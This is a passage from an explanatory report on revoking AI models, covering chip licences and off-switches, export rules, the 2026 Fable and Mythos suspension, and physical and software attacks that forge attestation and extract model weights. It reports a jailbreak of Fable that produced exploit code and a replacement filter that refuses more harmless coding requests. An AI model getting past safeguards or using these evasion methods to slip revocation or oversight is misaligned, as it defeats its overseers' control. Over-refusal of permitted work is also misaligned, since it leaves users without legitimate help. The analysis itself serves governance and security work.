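A regulator that stops issuing licences therefore knows how much more work the chip can do, but not when it will halt. Let A be the operations in one licence, k the number of unused licences the owner has stored, r the chip's speed and u the fraction of time it is busy. Then

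revocation delay ≤ (k + 1)A / (ur)

A chip in continuous use with three licences in reserve could run for another 46 days. This delay grows without limit as u approaches zero.

A model with 70 billion parameters needs roughly 140 billion operations for each token (a word or part of a word) that it reads or writes. At 7,000 tokens per discharge letter, most of them from the patient's record, one licence for 10<sup>21</sup> operations would cover about a million letters. A hospital like St Aldhelm's, producing 200 letters a day, would take 14 years to use it up. A licence for one day's letters would need only 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations, which a busy data centre would use up in just over three minutes. The regulator would have to size licences for each customer, and a licence that was too large could delay revocation by years.

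Petrie chose to count clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's circuits, instead of operations. His example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use in 5.8 days. If the meter keeps counting while the chip waits for work, the licence expires almost as predictably as a lease. An owner who halves the chip's clock speed makes the licence last twice as long but gets no extra work from the chip in that time.

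Stored licences let the hospital restart its servers when the outside connection is down, but the hospital can also save them for use after a revocation. Petrie suggests that the regulator issue more licences only after the chip provides signed evidence that it has used its old ones. In his design, a chip that loses power also loses whatever is left of its current licence.

### Ten thousand switches on one chip

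A firmware check is a single target, so one successful attack can unlock the chip. In his 2025 paper on embedded off-switches, Petrie proposes spreading thousands of small licence-checking circuits, called security blocks, over each chip. Each block controls a simple piece of logic the chip needs, such as a circuit that adds two numbers or a switch that routes data. When a block's allowance runs out, that logic stops working and the chip produces wrong results.

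Each block's allowance is zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a nonce, which the chip's owner passes to the authoriser, and the authoriser returns a licence signed for that nonce. The block then adds the licence's allowance to its own and subtracts one for every operation it performs.

The added circuitry looks small relative to the chip. Petrie relies on a published circuit that checks signatures with fewer than 9,000 logic gates, and estimates 40,000 transistors for a whole block. Ten thousand blocks would then need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. This estimate excludes the work of fitting the blocks in, which Petrie expects to complicate the chip's physical design.

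The large number of blocks is meant to favour the defender. If an attacker has a 99.9% chance of disabling any one block without damaging the chip, and the attempts are independent, the chance of disabling all 10,000 is about 1 in 22,000. But the attempts won't be independent if every block has the same flaw, because a method that defeats one block will then defeat them all. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several designs on each chip.

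One of these designs uses no cryptography. The manufacturer stores 10,000 secret bits in the block and gives the authoriser a copy. Each nonce selects 50 of these bits, and a valid licence must contain them. After 100 monthly licences, an eavesdropper may have learned half the secret, so about 25 bits of the next licence would still be unknown. Guessing them takes about 2<sup>25</sup> attempts, or roughly a year if the block imposes a one-second delay per attempt.

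The design assumes that the chip's layout contains no path that avoids every block and that nobody added a back door during manufacture. To check, Petrie proposes auditing the layout and taking apart a sample of finished chips. He also assumes that the attacker wants a lot of chips. The main adversary he considers is a secret project that has a billion dollars and is trying to unlock at least 10,000. Rewiring chips by hand may be very expensive per chip, but an attacker needs only a few to run the hospital's model.

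An embedded off-switch also depends more on outside contact than the firmware scheme does, because the authoriser can't sign a licence until it has the nonce. If the servers at St Aldhelm's lose power, they can't do anything until they complete a new exchange with the authoriser. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to allow time to restore a broken connection, but these don't help after a power cut. He estimates that a chip must send out about 10 kilobytes of data, and notes that this may worry the owners of disconnected data centres, who would have to be sure that it contained nothing else. With 10,000 blocks and 128-bit nonces, the total would be 160 kilobytes.

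### A second processor that guards the first

In 2025, Petrie and colleagues proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which instead concentrate the checks in one place. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the work. A tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and an added guarantee processor, which sits between the chip and the outside world and can inspect everything that passes between them.

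If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a mechanism that wipes the enclosure's secret keys. The owner or a regulator could also configure the mechanism to disable the AI chip permanently by blowing microscopic fuses on it. The designers keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Remote control is possible only through operating licences, which expire, and firmware updates. For example, the guarantee processor could require an update every three months and block the chip if none arrived.

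*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of the same report, describes a milder use in which the guarantee processor only signs a certificate that the chip followed a rule, without blocking anything. The owner can show the certificate to whoever asks.

Petrie and colleagues worry about how much power an operating licence gives its issuer. They suggest basic rules, which they compare to a bill of rights, that would apply even after a licence had expired. One rule would always let chips run in clusters too small to do anything highly dangerous. That is sensible if the aim is to control the training of the most powerful models, which takes thousands of chips. But St Aldhelm's two servers might well qualify as a small cluster, in which case version 3 would keep running after the licence expired.

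*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares a single guarantee processor with blocks spread across the whole surface of a chip. The single processor is easier to protect physically, but it is also a single point of failure. Everything entering or leaving the chip has to pass through it, and Ansari finds no published estimate of how much this would slow the chip down.

### How much of this exists

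| Design | State of development |
|---|---|
| Intel On Demand | On sale; customers buy licences that unlock features of Intel's processors |
| Work counters on the H100 | Shipped for debugging, and accessible through firmware |
| Offline licensing in firmware | Described only |
| Guarantee processor in an enclosure | Described only |
| Embedded off-switches | Described only, with a size estimate based on published circuits |

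Intel On Demand shows that a company can sell chips whose functions depend on a digital licence. It is weaker evidence about security, because cheating it unlocks some extra features, while cheating an AI licence might unlock thousands of forbidden chips. Ansari considers the H100's existing counters the cheapest starting point but also the easiest to defeat.

Neither of Petrie's papers reports a prototype or a simulation. In 2024 he estimated that a chip maker could produce a proof of concept of the firmware in three months and a more robust version in six. Two years later, Ansari still classed guarantee processors and embedded off-switches as plausible designs without working prototypes. He considered licensing that builds on existing commercial security features closer to ready, needing engineering but no fundamental research.

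New hardware would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that the chips would then take another four years to spread widely enough. If the firms had started at the end of 2026, licensed chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

### Stopping a chip is different from stopping a model

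A chip licence controls a chip rather than a particular model, so it is poorly suited to a developer who wants to withdraw one model. Suppose St Aldhelm's also uses its two servers to run version 2 and a program that reads X-rays, and that an administrator has saved a readable copy of version 3. The table compares what happens if the servers' chip licences expire with what happens if the developer withdraws the key to version 3 and the runtime's lease ends.

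| What is running | Chip licences run out | Key to version 3 withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Version 3 in the approved runtime | Stops | Stops |
| Version 2 on the same servers | Stops | Continues |
| The X-ray program on the same servers | Stops | Continues |
| The readable copy on the same servers, in another runtime | Stops | Continues |
| The readable copy on an unlicensed chip | Continues | Continues |

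The fourth row shows the advantage that advocates of chip licences have in mind. The second and third rows show the drawback, which is that the hospital loses harmless programs along with the faulty one. The last row shows the most serious weakness. Because the licence stays with the chip, an administrator can keep running the model by moving the weights to a machine with older chips.

Unlicensed chips would remain available for a long time. Petrie cites an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Owen that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip required a licence, the unlicensed ones would have about 4% of the total computing power after four years, even if none wore out. That might satisfy a government trying to prevent an enormous training run, because a developer would struggle to gather enough old chips in one place, but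 someone who already has the weights needs only a handful of chips to run the model.

The two aims also call for different authorities. Petrie wants a regulator to issue the licences, and thinks chip makers should not decide who gets one because refusing customers could bring them bad publicity. A developer that wanted to use such a system to withdraw version 3 would have to persuade the regulator to shut down a hospital's computers.

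### Can a licence name a model?

A licence that applied to one model would avoid most of this collateral damage. In his off-switch paper, Petrie leaves this to future work, suggesting that licences might permit computation "only for specific model weights or approved workloads". His firmware design doesn't have to distinguish one type of work from another, so he expects it to be simpler to build than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA introduced in 2021.

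The chip would first have to recognise the model. It could compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights as they load and compare it with a list of banned models. But changing a single parameter changes the fingerprint while barely affecting the model's behaviour, so the hospital could evade the ban in seconds.

A list of approved models is much harder to evade, because an altered copy of version 3 wouldn't be on it. But the chip would also refuse any unapproved model, including one the hospital had trained for itself. Petrie and colleagues describe a compromise in which an authority signs common models as safe, and chips without an operating licence may run only those. As they present it, the approval would be irrevocable, and they acknowledge that a model's dangers may become apparent only long after its release. If an authority had signed version 3 before anyone noticed the missing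 allergies, nobody could withdraw it from these chips.

Altered copies might also be traceable. In the flexible-guarantee design, each guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt to its results, recording the computation and data used to produce them. If the hospital trained version 3 further on its own records, the receipts would show where the new model came from, and the chip could apply the same restriction to it. This tracing stops working if anyone moves readable weights to a chip without a guarantee processor.

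The design therefore also needs encryption. Petrie and colleagues propose that guarantee processors encrypt a model's weights before they leave the enclosure, so that only particular approved devices can decrypt them. This combines the chip licence with a decryption key. An unlicensed chip can't run the weights because it can't decrypt them, and an approved device can enforce conditions on that model alone. Encryption doesn't help if readable copies of the weights are already in circulation, the case where a chip licence seemed to have the greatest advantage over a key.

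Al Ramiah and colleagues include "model locking" among the technical measures in their plan, but they acknowledge that some of the measures aren't ready for use, particularly those that need changes to hardware.

### What chip makers had shipped and what Congress wanted

By late 2026, practical work on chip security focused on finding out where chips were. US export rules restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade them by shipping chips through other countries. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains one way to check a chip's location. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, as long as nobody has extracted its signing key. Transformer reports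 a successful demonstration with H100 chips.

NVIDIA opposes kill switches in its products but has moved towards location checks. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the company announced a new requirement for neoclouds (firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. They would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for US government audits. An industry group that includes NVIDIA had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

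The main bill on the subject, the Chip Security Act, dates from May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office says the required mechanisms could be on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers, and expects the Commerce Department's export-control bureau to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees. An authority that issued licences to every AI chip would be a much larger undertaking.

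In June, Huizenga (2026) offered a version of the bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, as an addition to the annual defence legislation. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a way to verify whether exported AI chips had been illegally diverted. The department could waive the requirement if it put US companies at an undue disadvantage. The text states that nothing in it directs the department to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", to require physical changes to chips for location checks, or to apply the rules to chips inside the United States. This wording doesn't prohibit a chip maker from adding an off-switch voluntarily.

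By November, the Senate's defence bill included the Chip Security Act, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported. In early December, according to Eastland, congressional leaders agreed to put the act in the final defence package with minimal changes, but Congress had not yet passed the package. If St Aldhelm's were outside the United States, a law like the June text could require proof that its chips had not gone to a country such as China, but it would not require anyone to be able to switch them off.

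## The case against a remote switch

European politicians object that a foreign government could use a kill switch to cut off their hospitals and companies. The US defence department objects to a supplier that might interrupt a military operation. NVIDIA warns that attackers would take over a switch. Other critics doubt that stopping one model achieves much when users can move to another.

### The suspension of Fable and Mythos

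European opposition hardened in June 2026, when a US order led Anthropic to disable its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. Anthropic had released them on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of organisations that defend software against attack. Amazon researchers got around Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

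Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that US officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), a formal order followed at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

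The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties (News Times, 2026). It applied even to foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore cut off everyone's access to the two models, including Americans', and left its other models running.

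On 26 June the Commerce Department let approved organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day after an absence of nearly 19 days. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. According to Frenkel and Swanson, in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*, Lutnick's final letter reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

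The loss of access weakened the cyber capabilities of allied countries, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Between outrage and political pressure* reported that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said British researchers, companies and hospitals had been using or testing the technology.

Anthropic cut off hosted access. Users had never had a copy of the weights, so there were none to recall. The episode is good evidence of how quickly a government can make a developer close a service, but it did not test any way of stopping a model on a customer's own machines.

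### Dependence on another country's government

Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, called AI critical infrastructure, as essential as electricity, and argued that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Fortune (2026) also quotes Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, as saying Europe can't keep building on access that a foreign government can switch off overnight.

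The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) describes the suspension as an often-discussed threat becoming real. It cites the earlier case of Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court who lost access to American digital services after the United States sanctioned him. The council adds that hosting data and computers in France might help in negotiations with Washington but wouldn't prevent a cut-off of American services.

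Whether local hosting helps depends on the switch. Suppose St Aldhelm's is in Europe, its developer is American, and a similar order covers its model. If the model needs no renewal, the hospital might lose updates and support but would keep its summaries. If the model has a 60-minute lease and an American key broker, the hospital would lose its summaries about an hour after the developer stops renewing. The US government would only need to forbid the developer from signing the next token. Default-deny gives the developer's government nearly the same power over a model running in a European hospital as over a hosted service. This objection is much weaker against stop orders, which the hospital can block.

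It isn't clear that export law reaches that far. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. A renewal token would raise a similar question. But a developer facing criminal penalties is unlikely to keep signing tokens while the question is unresolved. Anthropic complied within hours, although it disagreed with the order.

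A lease also couldn't have separated Americans from foreigners, because the token identifies a machine and a model, not the doctor who reads the summary. An American hospital with one foreign doctor would have had the same problem as Anthropic.

In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis replies that the order was not aimed at Europe. Officials had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily from all users. Export control was the strongest tool they could use immediately, and it distinguishes people by nationality. Christakis finds no comparably clear and immediate power to stop Americans from using a model inside the United States. Emergency economic powers require a threat largely from abroad, the Defense Production Act mainly directs companies to supply things, and no agency can recall software as the Food and Drug Administration can recall products.

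This account of the motive is convincing, but a hospital that loses its model suffers the same harm whatever the motive. Christakis accepts that the dependence is real and argues for better procedures, including notice to allies.

Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, also considers the fears overblown, because Washington can put pressure on its allies without hurting its own most profitable companies. He recommends that Washington guarantee access. When the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, in late June, its most senior digital official asked for such guarantees but did not get any.

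Europeans disagree about the remedy. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wants Europe to develop and run its own models, but Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that it could match Mythos or Fable. He would secure access through contracts tied to data centre investment and backed by credible trade threats, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Many companies have so far prioritised performance. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that Thales and Telefónica both signed agreements with Google Cloud in May, a month before the suspension.

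### A supplier that could stop a military operation

The US defence department made the opposite complaint to Europe's. It feared that a company, not a government, would use the switch.

Anthropic's usage policy forbids using its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. After contract talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved in March 2026 to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. In a court filing, the Defense Department argued that Anthropic "could attempt to disable its technology" or alter the model's behaviour, before or during a military operation, if it felt its red lines were being crossed. Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security* quotes the passage.

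Anthropic denies that it has this ability. In a filing quoted by AI News (2026), company representative Ramasamy wrote that it maintains no back door or remote kill switch and that its staff can't log into a department system to change or disable a model. The company can supply updates only if the government and its cloud provider approve them. In April, Anthropic told a federal appeals court in Washington that it has no visibility into its models and no technical way to stop them once the Pentagon has deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

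By then, the Washington court had refused to pause the designation, while a California judge had granted Anthropic's request in a parallel case. Ghaffary and Eastland reported in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the lawsuit was still running at the start of July. The filings establish what each side claims, but they are weaker evidence about the technology because Anthropic had a strong interest in denying that it could interfere.

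The developer's account is consistent with the June suspension, when it disabled Fable for everyone in an evening. It could do that because it controlled the service. The developer says that someone else runs the machines on the Pentagon's systems and approves every change. If that is correct, a leading developer has delivered its models to a powerful customer and has no way to withdraw them.

Removing the switch addresses only part of the department's complaint. Before delivering a model, a developer could still train it to behave differently. Anthropic replies that the Pentagon can test each model before using it.

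Supporters of revocation have little to offer such a customer. A developer could promise in the contract never to refuse renewal during an operation, but the department would be trusting the company it has just called a risk. A lease long enough to outlast any operation would reassure the department more but be much less useful to the developer. If an armed force rejects both, the developer has to decide whether to deliver the model at all. Hospitals have the same worry to a lesser degree, and a contract that says when the developer may stop the model does more to reassure them.

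### A target for attackers

In an August 2025 statement titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, David Reber, NVIDIA's chief security officer, argued that kill switches in chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and would damage trust in American technology. He rejected the comparison with remotely wiping a phone, a feature the owner chooses and controls, because a switch in a chip is permanent and outside the owner's control. NVIDIA had a commercial reason to take this position, since Chinese regulators had summoned it days earlier over alleged back doors in chips it sold in China.

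Researchers who do not sell chips have raised the same concern. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues discuss chip licences that a regulator would renew remotely, and warn that such controls bring their own security risks.

NVIDIA has since accepted some remote oversight, including location tracking for foreign neoclouds and, in its reference design, a way to disable keys in an emergency. Neither measure contradicts Reber, because neither stops the chip. But a key broker serving thousands of hospitals would attract attackers for the same reason a switch in every chip would.

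The standard reply is to divide the switch so that no single key controls every customer's access. Suppose a developer serves 1,000 hospitals and each signing key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year. The table compares using one key for all the hospitals with using a separate key for each. It assumes that thefts are independent and that thieves use every key they steal.

| | One key | 1,000 keys |
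|---|---|---|
| Hospitals stopped in an average year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one theft in a year | 1% | Over 99.9% |
| Chance that a thief can stop 30 or more hospitals in a year | 1% | Less than one in a million |

Separate keys leave the average harm unchanged, but they replace a rare national emergency with more frequent local ones. This is better for hospitals, because a hospital can send patients to its neighbours only if the neighbours' systems still work. The benefit disappears if the developer keeps all 1,000 keys in one place, where a single break-in would expose them all. Threshold signing makes each theft harder, so a careful developer would use it along with separate keys.

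An attacker can misuse leases by keeping the renewal servers offline, for instance by flooding them with traffic, until every lease has run out. Neither measure prevents this, and it doesn't require forging a signature or stealing a key, as misusing a stop order does. The earlier formula for false stops leaves out such attacks because it assumes that outages are accidents that end by themselves. Longer leases give the defenders more time to restore the servers.

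### Moving to another model

The June suspension is also critics' best evidence that a switch can be futile. Anthropic tested other models on the material in Amazon's report. Several less capable models identified the same vulnerabilities as Fable, and every model tested, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one. The order left all of these models running, so anyone could still get that output from them.

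Anthropic was defending its product, but some officials seem to have moved towards its view. Christakis cites a New York Times report that some of them later considered the document that prompted the alarm misleading, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities.

The argument doesn't apply to everything the two models can do. Anthropic says that Mythos finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model. An attacker who lost Mythos would have to use something worse, at least until a competitor caught up. A switch is therefore most useful while a model is clearly ahead, and becomes less useful against misuse as other models reach the same level.

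Substitution matters much less for other kinds of revocation. If version 3 leaves drug allergies out of discharge letters, the developer wants St Aldhelm's to move to another model. If the hospital has stopped paying, the developer wants to protect its income and doesn't mind if the hospital gets its summaries elsewhere.

The substitution and dependence arguments also weaken each other when applied to the same user and model. If the user can easily replace the model, losing it does little harm. If nothing can replace it, the loss is serious but the switch is not futile. A critic can still hold both views about different models or different users, such as a criminal who needs only an ordinary model and a bank's security team that needs the best one.

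Reiners thinks that, in the longer term, fear of an American switch may push Europeans towards Chinese open-weight models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, which he considers comparable in performance and much cheaper to run. Nobody can withdraw those models once people have downloaded them, so a switch that drives enough customers away could leave fewer models under anyone's control. He notes that the Trump administration accepted similar reasoning in 2025, when it relaxed controls on NVIDIA's chips to avoid handing the Chinese market to Huawei.

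Other critics point out that there may be no single place to stop an AI system. An agent can run on one company's computers, call a second company's model and store its data with a third. Even Fable was available through several companies. When the controls ended, Anthropic restored its own services first and promised access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible. A developer can't stop all of such a system, but revoking access to weights is a smaller task because it only has to reach every usable copy of one model. Whatever else the agent is connected to can keep running.

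### Limits that supporters would accept

Some of the June order's harshest critics still want governments to be able to stop a model. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, ridicules the reasons for the order but says the White House needs to be able to have such a model taken offline when it has a good reason. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set out in statute, and that this order didn't meet that standard.

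Supporters propose five limits on a switch. The June order lacked most of them:

| Limit | In June 2026 | Objection it helps to meet |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Two models, but every user | Security |
| Several signers | One cabinet secretary signed | Security; dependence, if the signers are in different countries |
| Public log | A private letter, which Bloomberg published four days later | Dependence, by exposing misuse |
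| Notice period | Under five hours between the letter and the cut-off | Dependence, outside emergencies |
| Agreed fallback | Anthropic's other models kept running | Dependence, for ordinary work |

None of the five addresses the substitution argument. They only partly address the Pentagon's objection, because a supplier can follow every rule and still stop the model.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that Lutnick's order had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required, as S&P Global (2026) reported. Signers in several countries would be a stronger check. If renewal servers in the United States, France and Canada could each extend the hospital's lease without the others, an order from Washington would stop only one of them, and the model would keep running. But revoking a dangerous model would require all three to refuse,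 so one reluctant signer could keep it running.

A public log works well with stop orders. Each entry includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before, so nobody can remove or alter an old order undetected, and the runtime can reject any order that isn't in the log. Leases are harder to log because the authority can revoke access by not renewing them, so it would have to promise to publish every refusal. A lapsed lease with no published refusal would then suggest a fault, an attack or a broken promise. The log can't restore the service, but the hospital's lawyers could use it to decide which of these to investigate.

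Advance notice is impossible when someone is using the model in an attack, and a government can always claim an emergency to avoid giving it. A long lease provides a notice period that no later order to the developer can shorten. If St Aldhelm's had a 30-day lease that it renewed every day, it would always have at least 29 days left, enough to outlast the 19-day suspension. The developer could still send a stop order, and a hospital whose servers had been taken over by an intruder would probably obey it at once, but a hospital that wanted to keep using the model could do so for up to a month. The length of the lease therefore determines how long a host can override the developer's decision. A developer might reasonably allow a month for a model that summarises records, but not for one like Mythos.

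A fallback has to cover the work the customer can't postpone. Anthropic's older models were probably adequate for most people who lost Fable, but they were less useful to the defenders who had Mythos because it was better than anything else at finding flaws. A fallback for St Aldhelm's is easier to provide, but if St Aldhelm's fears a foreign order, the fallback must not need a key from the country that could issue it.

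## Whether a host can be kept from retaining the weights

Withholding the key ends a host's access to a model only if the host never obtained the key itself or a readable copy of the weights. Most hosts would never try to obtain either. Others might keep a copy by accident, to save money, or because an intruder or a government controls their servers.

### A careless host

Staff at St Aldhelm's might accidentally lose track of copies of the weights by losing a backup drive, forgetting an old server in a cupboard or returning a faulty disk to its manufacturer. Encryption makes these mistakes harmless. Attestation catches others. For example, if an administrator turns off the GPU's protected mode while looking for a fault and forgets to turn it back on, the broker withholds the key at the next start.

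Snapshots are a less obvious way for a host to retain the weights. A snapshot saves a virtual machine's entire state, including its memory, so that staff can restore it later. If the machine is an ordinary one, the snapshot would contain the decrypted weights. A confidential virtual machine runs on a processor that encrypts its memory, so a snapshot taken from outside is unreadable. The developer should therefore never send the key to an ordinary machine, even for a week of testing, because the decrypted weights could survive in a backup for years.

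A contract works well with a careless host, because the host wants to comply. The contract can require the hospital to report lost equipment and forbid it to run tests on unprotected machines. The main remaining danger is an export function in the approved runtime, which a well-meaning administrator might use to back up the weights.

### A host that would profit from keeping the model

Suppose St Aldhelm's pays $200,000 a year for its model. With a readable copy, it could cancel the contract and use the model for another ten years, saving $2 million. Let G be the host's gain, P the penalty in the contract and p the chance that the developer finds out. Keeping the copy pays on average if

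G > pP

With a penalty of $4 million, keeping the weights pays if the chance of discovery is below 50%. A public hospital with hundreds of employees would probably expect somebody to talk. A small company that uses the model privately might put the chance near zero, so no realistic penalty would deter it.

As Help Net Security points out, the developer has no technical way to enforce a contract once the weights have left its data centre. Encryption and attestation are meant to provide one. They prevent the hospital from copying a readable file or editing the runtime, but the hospital owns the building and can open the servers.

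### Physical attacks on protected hardware

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, while Intel's SGX protects individual programs. Between September 2025 and September 2026, researchers and chip makers disclosed at least five attacks on these products that require physical access to the server. The Hacker News (2025) covered WireTap, one of the earliest, and *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent.

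The equipment for these attacks is cheap. KU Leuven says the module its researchers built for Battering RAM cost less than 50 euros, and SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* puts the cost of DDRop's equipment at under $200. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they spent less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The earlier figure is most of St Aldhelm's annual licence fee, while $1,000 is less than two days' worth of it.

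The makers mostly decline to fix these weaknesses. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) treats physical attacks of this kind as out of scope. AMD planned no mitigations for Battering RAM or TEE.fail, according to its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) also places the fifth attack outside the threat model, but lists firmware updates against it.

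| Attack | Products affected | What the attack obtained | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | SGX on third-generation Intel Xeon; AMD SEV-SNP | Sensitive data from protected servers | KU Leuven, Intel, AMD |
| WireTap | SGX on third-generation Intel Xeon | Keys that sign attestation | The Hacker News, Intel |
| TEE.fail | SGX and TDX on newer Intel Xeon; SEV-SNP on AMD Zen 5; NVIDIA's confidential computing, indirectly | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from inside an AMD-protected machine | Chuang and colleagues, Intel |
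| DDRop | Intel TDX and SGX; AMD SEV-SNP | Control of a TDX machine and forged attestation, with more limited effects on AMD | De Meulemeester and colleagues, SC Media |
| Attack on AMD's security processor | AMD EPYC 7003 to 9005 | Potentially, the ability to run code on the processor that manages SEV-SNP | AMD |

Chuang and colleagues explain that server processors of this kind rely on the data centre's operator for physical security, yet many customers use them to avoid trusting the operator. A developer that delivers weights to St Aldhelm's is one of those customers, because it wants protection from the hospital. The chip makers have said that they don't protect against someone in the hospital's position, which is consistent with how they designed the products.

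Specialists carried out these demonstrations, and few hospitals employ anyone who could repeat them. But the attacks may come to require less skill, since the DDRop team has released its design and code. SC Media reports that no simple software patch is possible. Chuang and colleagues say Intel has indicated that it can't update the memory encryption in its current processors, so they expect this type of attack to remain practical for the foreseeable future.

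### What an extracted signing key does to the broker

A key broker trusts attestation because only a genuine chip is supposed to have the signing key. A host that has extracted this key can sign false evidence containing the approved measurement, the broker's fresh nonce and a public key for which the host has the private key. This evidence passes every check, so the broker sends the host the model's decryption key. In a passage quoted by The Hacker News, the WireTap researchers say that an attacker can "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware".

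Stricter checks offer limited protection. A broker could insist on the latest firmware, but Chuang and colleagues extracted their Intel keys from fully updated machines with trusted status. The broker could also require evidence from the GPU, but they passed that check by presenting an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own while the workload ran without protection.

The host has to use the extracted key before the revocation, because the broker then refuses all requests for version 3, even perfectly forged ones. But after a single successful request, the impostor can save the readable weights and keep sending heartbeats so that nothing looks unusual. When the developer revokes access, the heartbeats stop, and the developer's log looks the same as it would for a hospital that had complied.

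A host may also be able to take the weights directly. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted a model's weights by studying encrypted data.

Encrypting each hospital's file with a different key doesn't limit the damage, because all the files decrypt to the same weights. Suppose a developer serves 1,000 hospitals and each has a 0.1% chance per year of someone extracting the weights. If these events are independent, the chance of at least one extraction in a year is

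1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 63%

With 20 hospitals it would be about 2%. If one hospital keeps a private copy, revocation fails only there, but it fails everywhere if that copy is published. The number of hosts therefore matters as much as how far the developer trusts each one.

### An intruder in the servers

An intruder who breaks into St Aldhelm's over the network can't attach equipment to the servers. Encryption makes a stolen weights file useless, and attestation keeps the intruder from replacing the runtime. The contract doesn't bind the intruder, but it can require the hospital to report the break-in quickly. Without that report, the developer may not know it needs to revoke access.

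Software-only attacks are more worrying in this case, and several appeared in 2026. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, which let a malicious host read and alter memory protected by SEV-SNP and forge attestation, with a 100% success rate. XCA's *Mior* (2026) reports the same kind of access through a related weakness. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root secret of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. These processors derive the signing key for each firmware version from that secret, so an attacker who has it can forge a report for any version, including the latest.

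A maker can often fix a software weakness with new firmware, and the broker can then refuse servers that haven't installed it. But if someone has already extracted a root secret, new firmware can't undo that.

A host could also reach the weights through the small computers that help to run and manage data centre servers. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* describes work by the security company Eclypsium showing that an attacker with access to one of these computers could read and change an AI machine's memory in under a minute. The attack works only if certain security settings are off, and NVIDIA says strong memory protections block it. The developer should therefore have the broker check those settings where attestation reports them.

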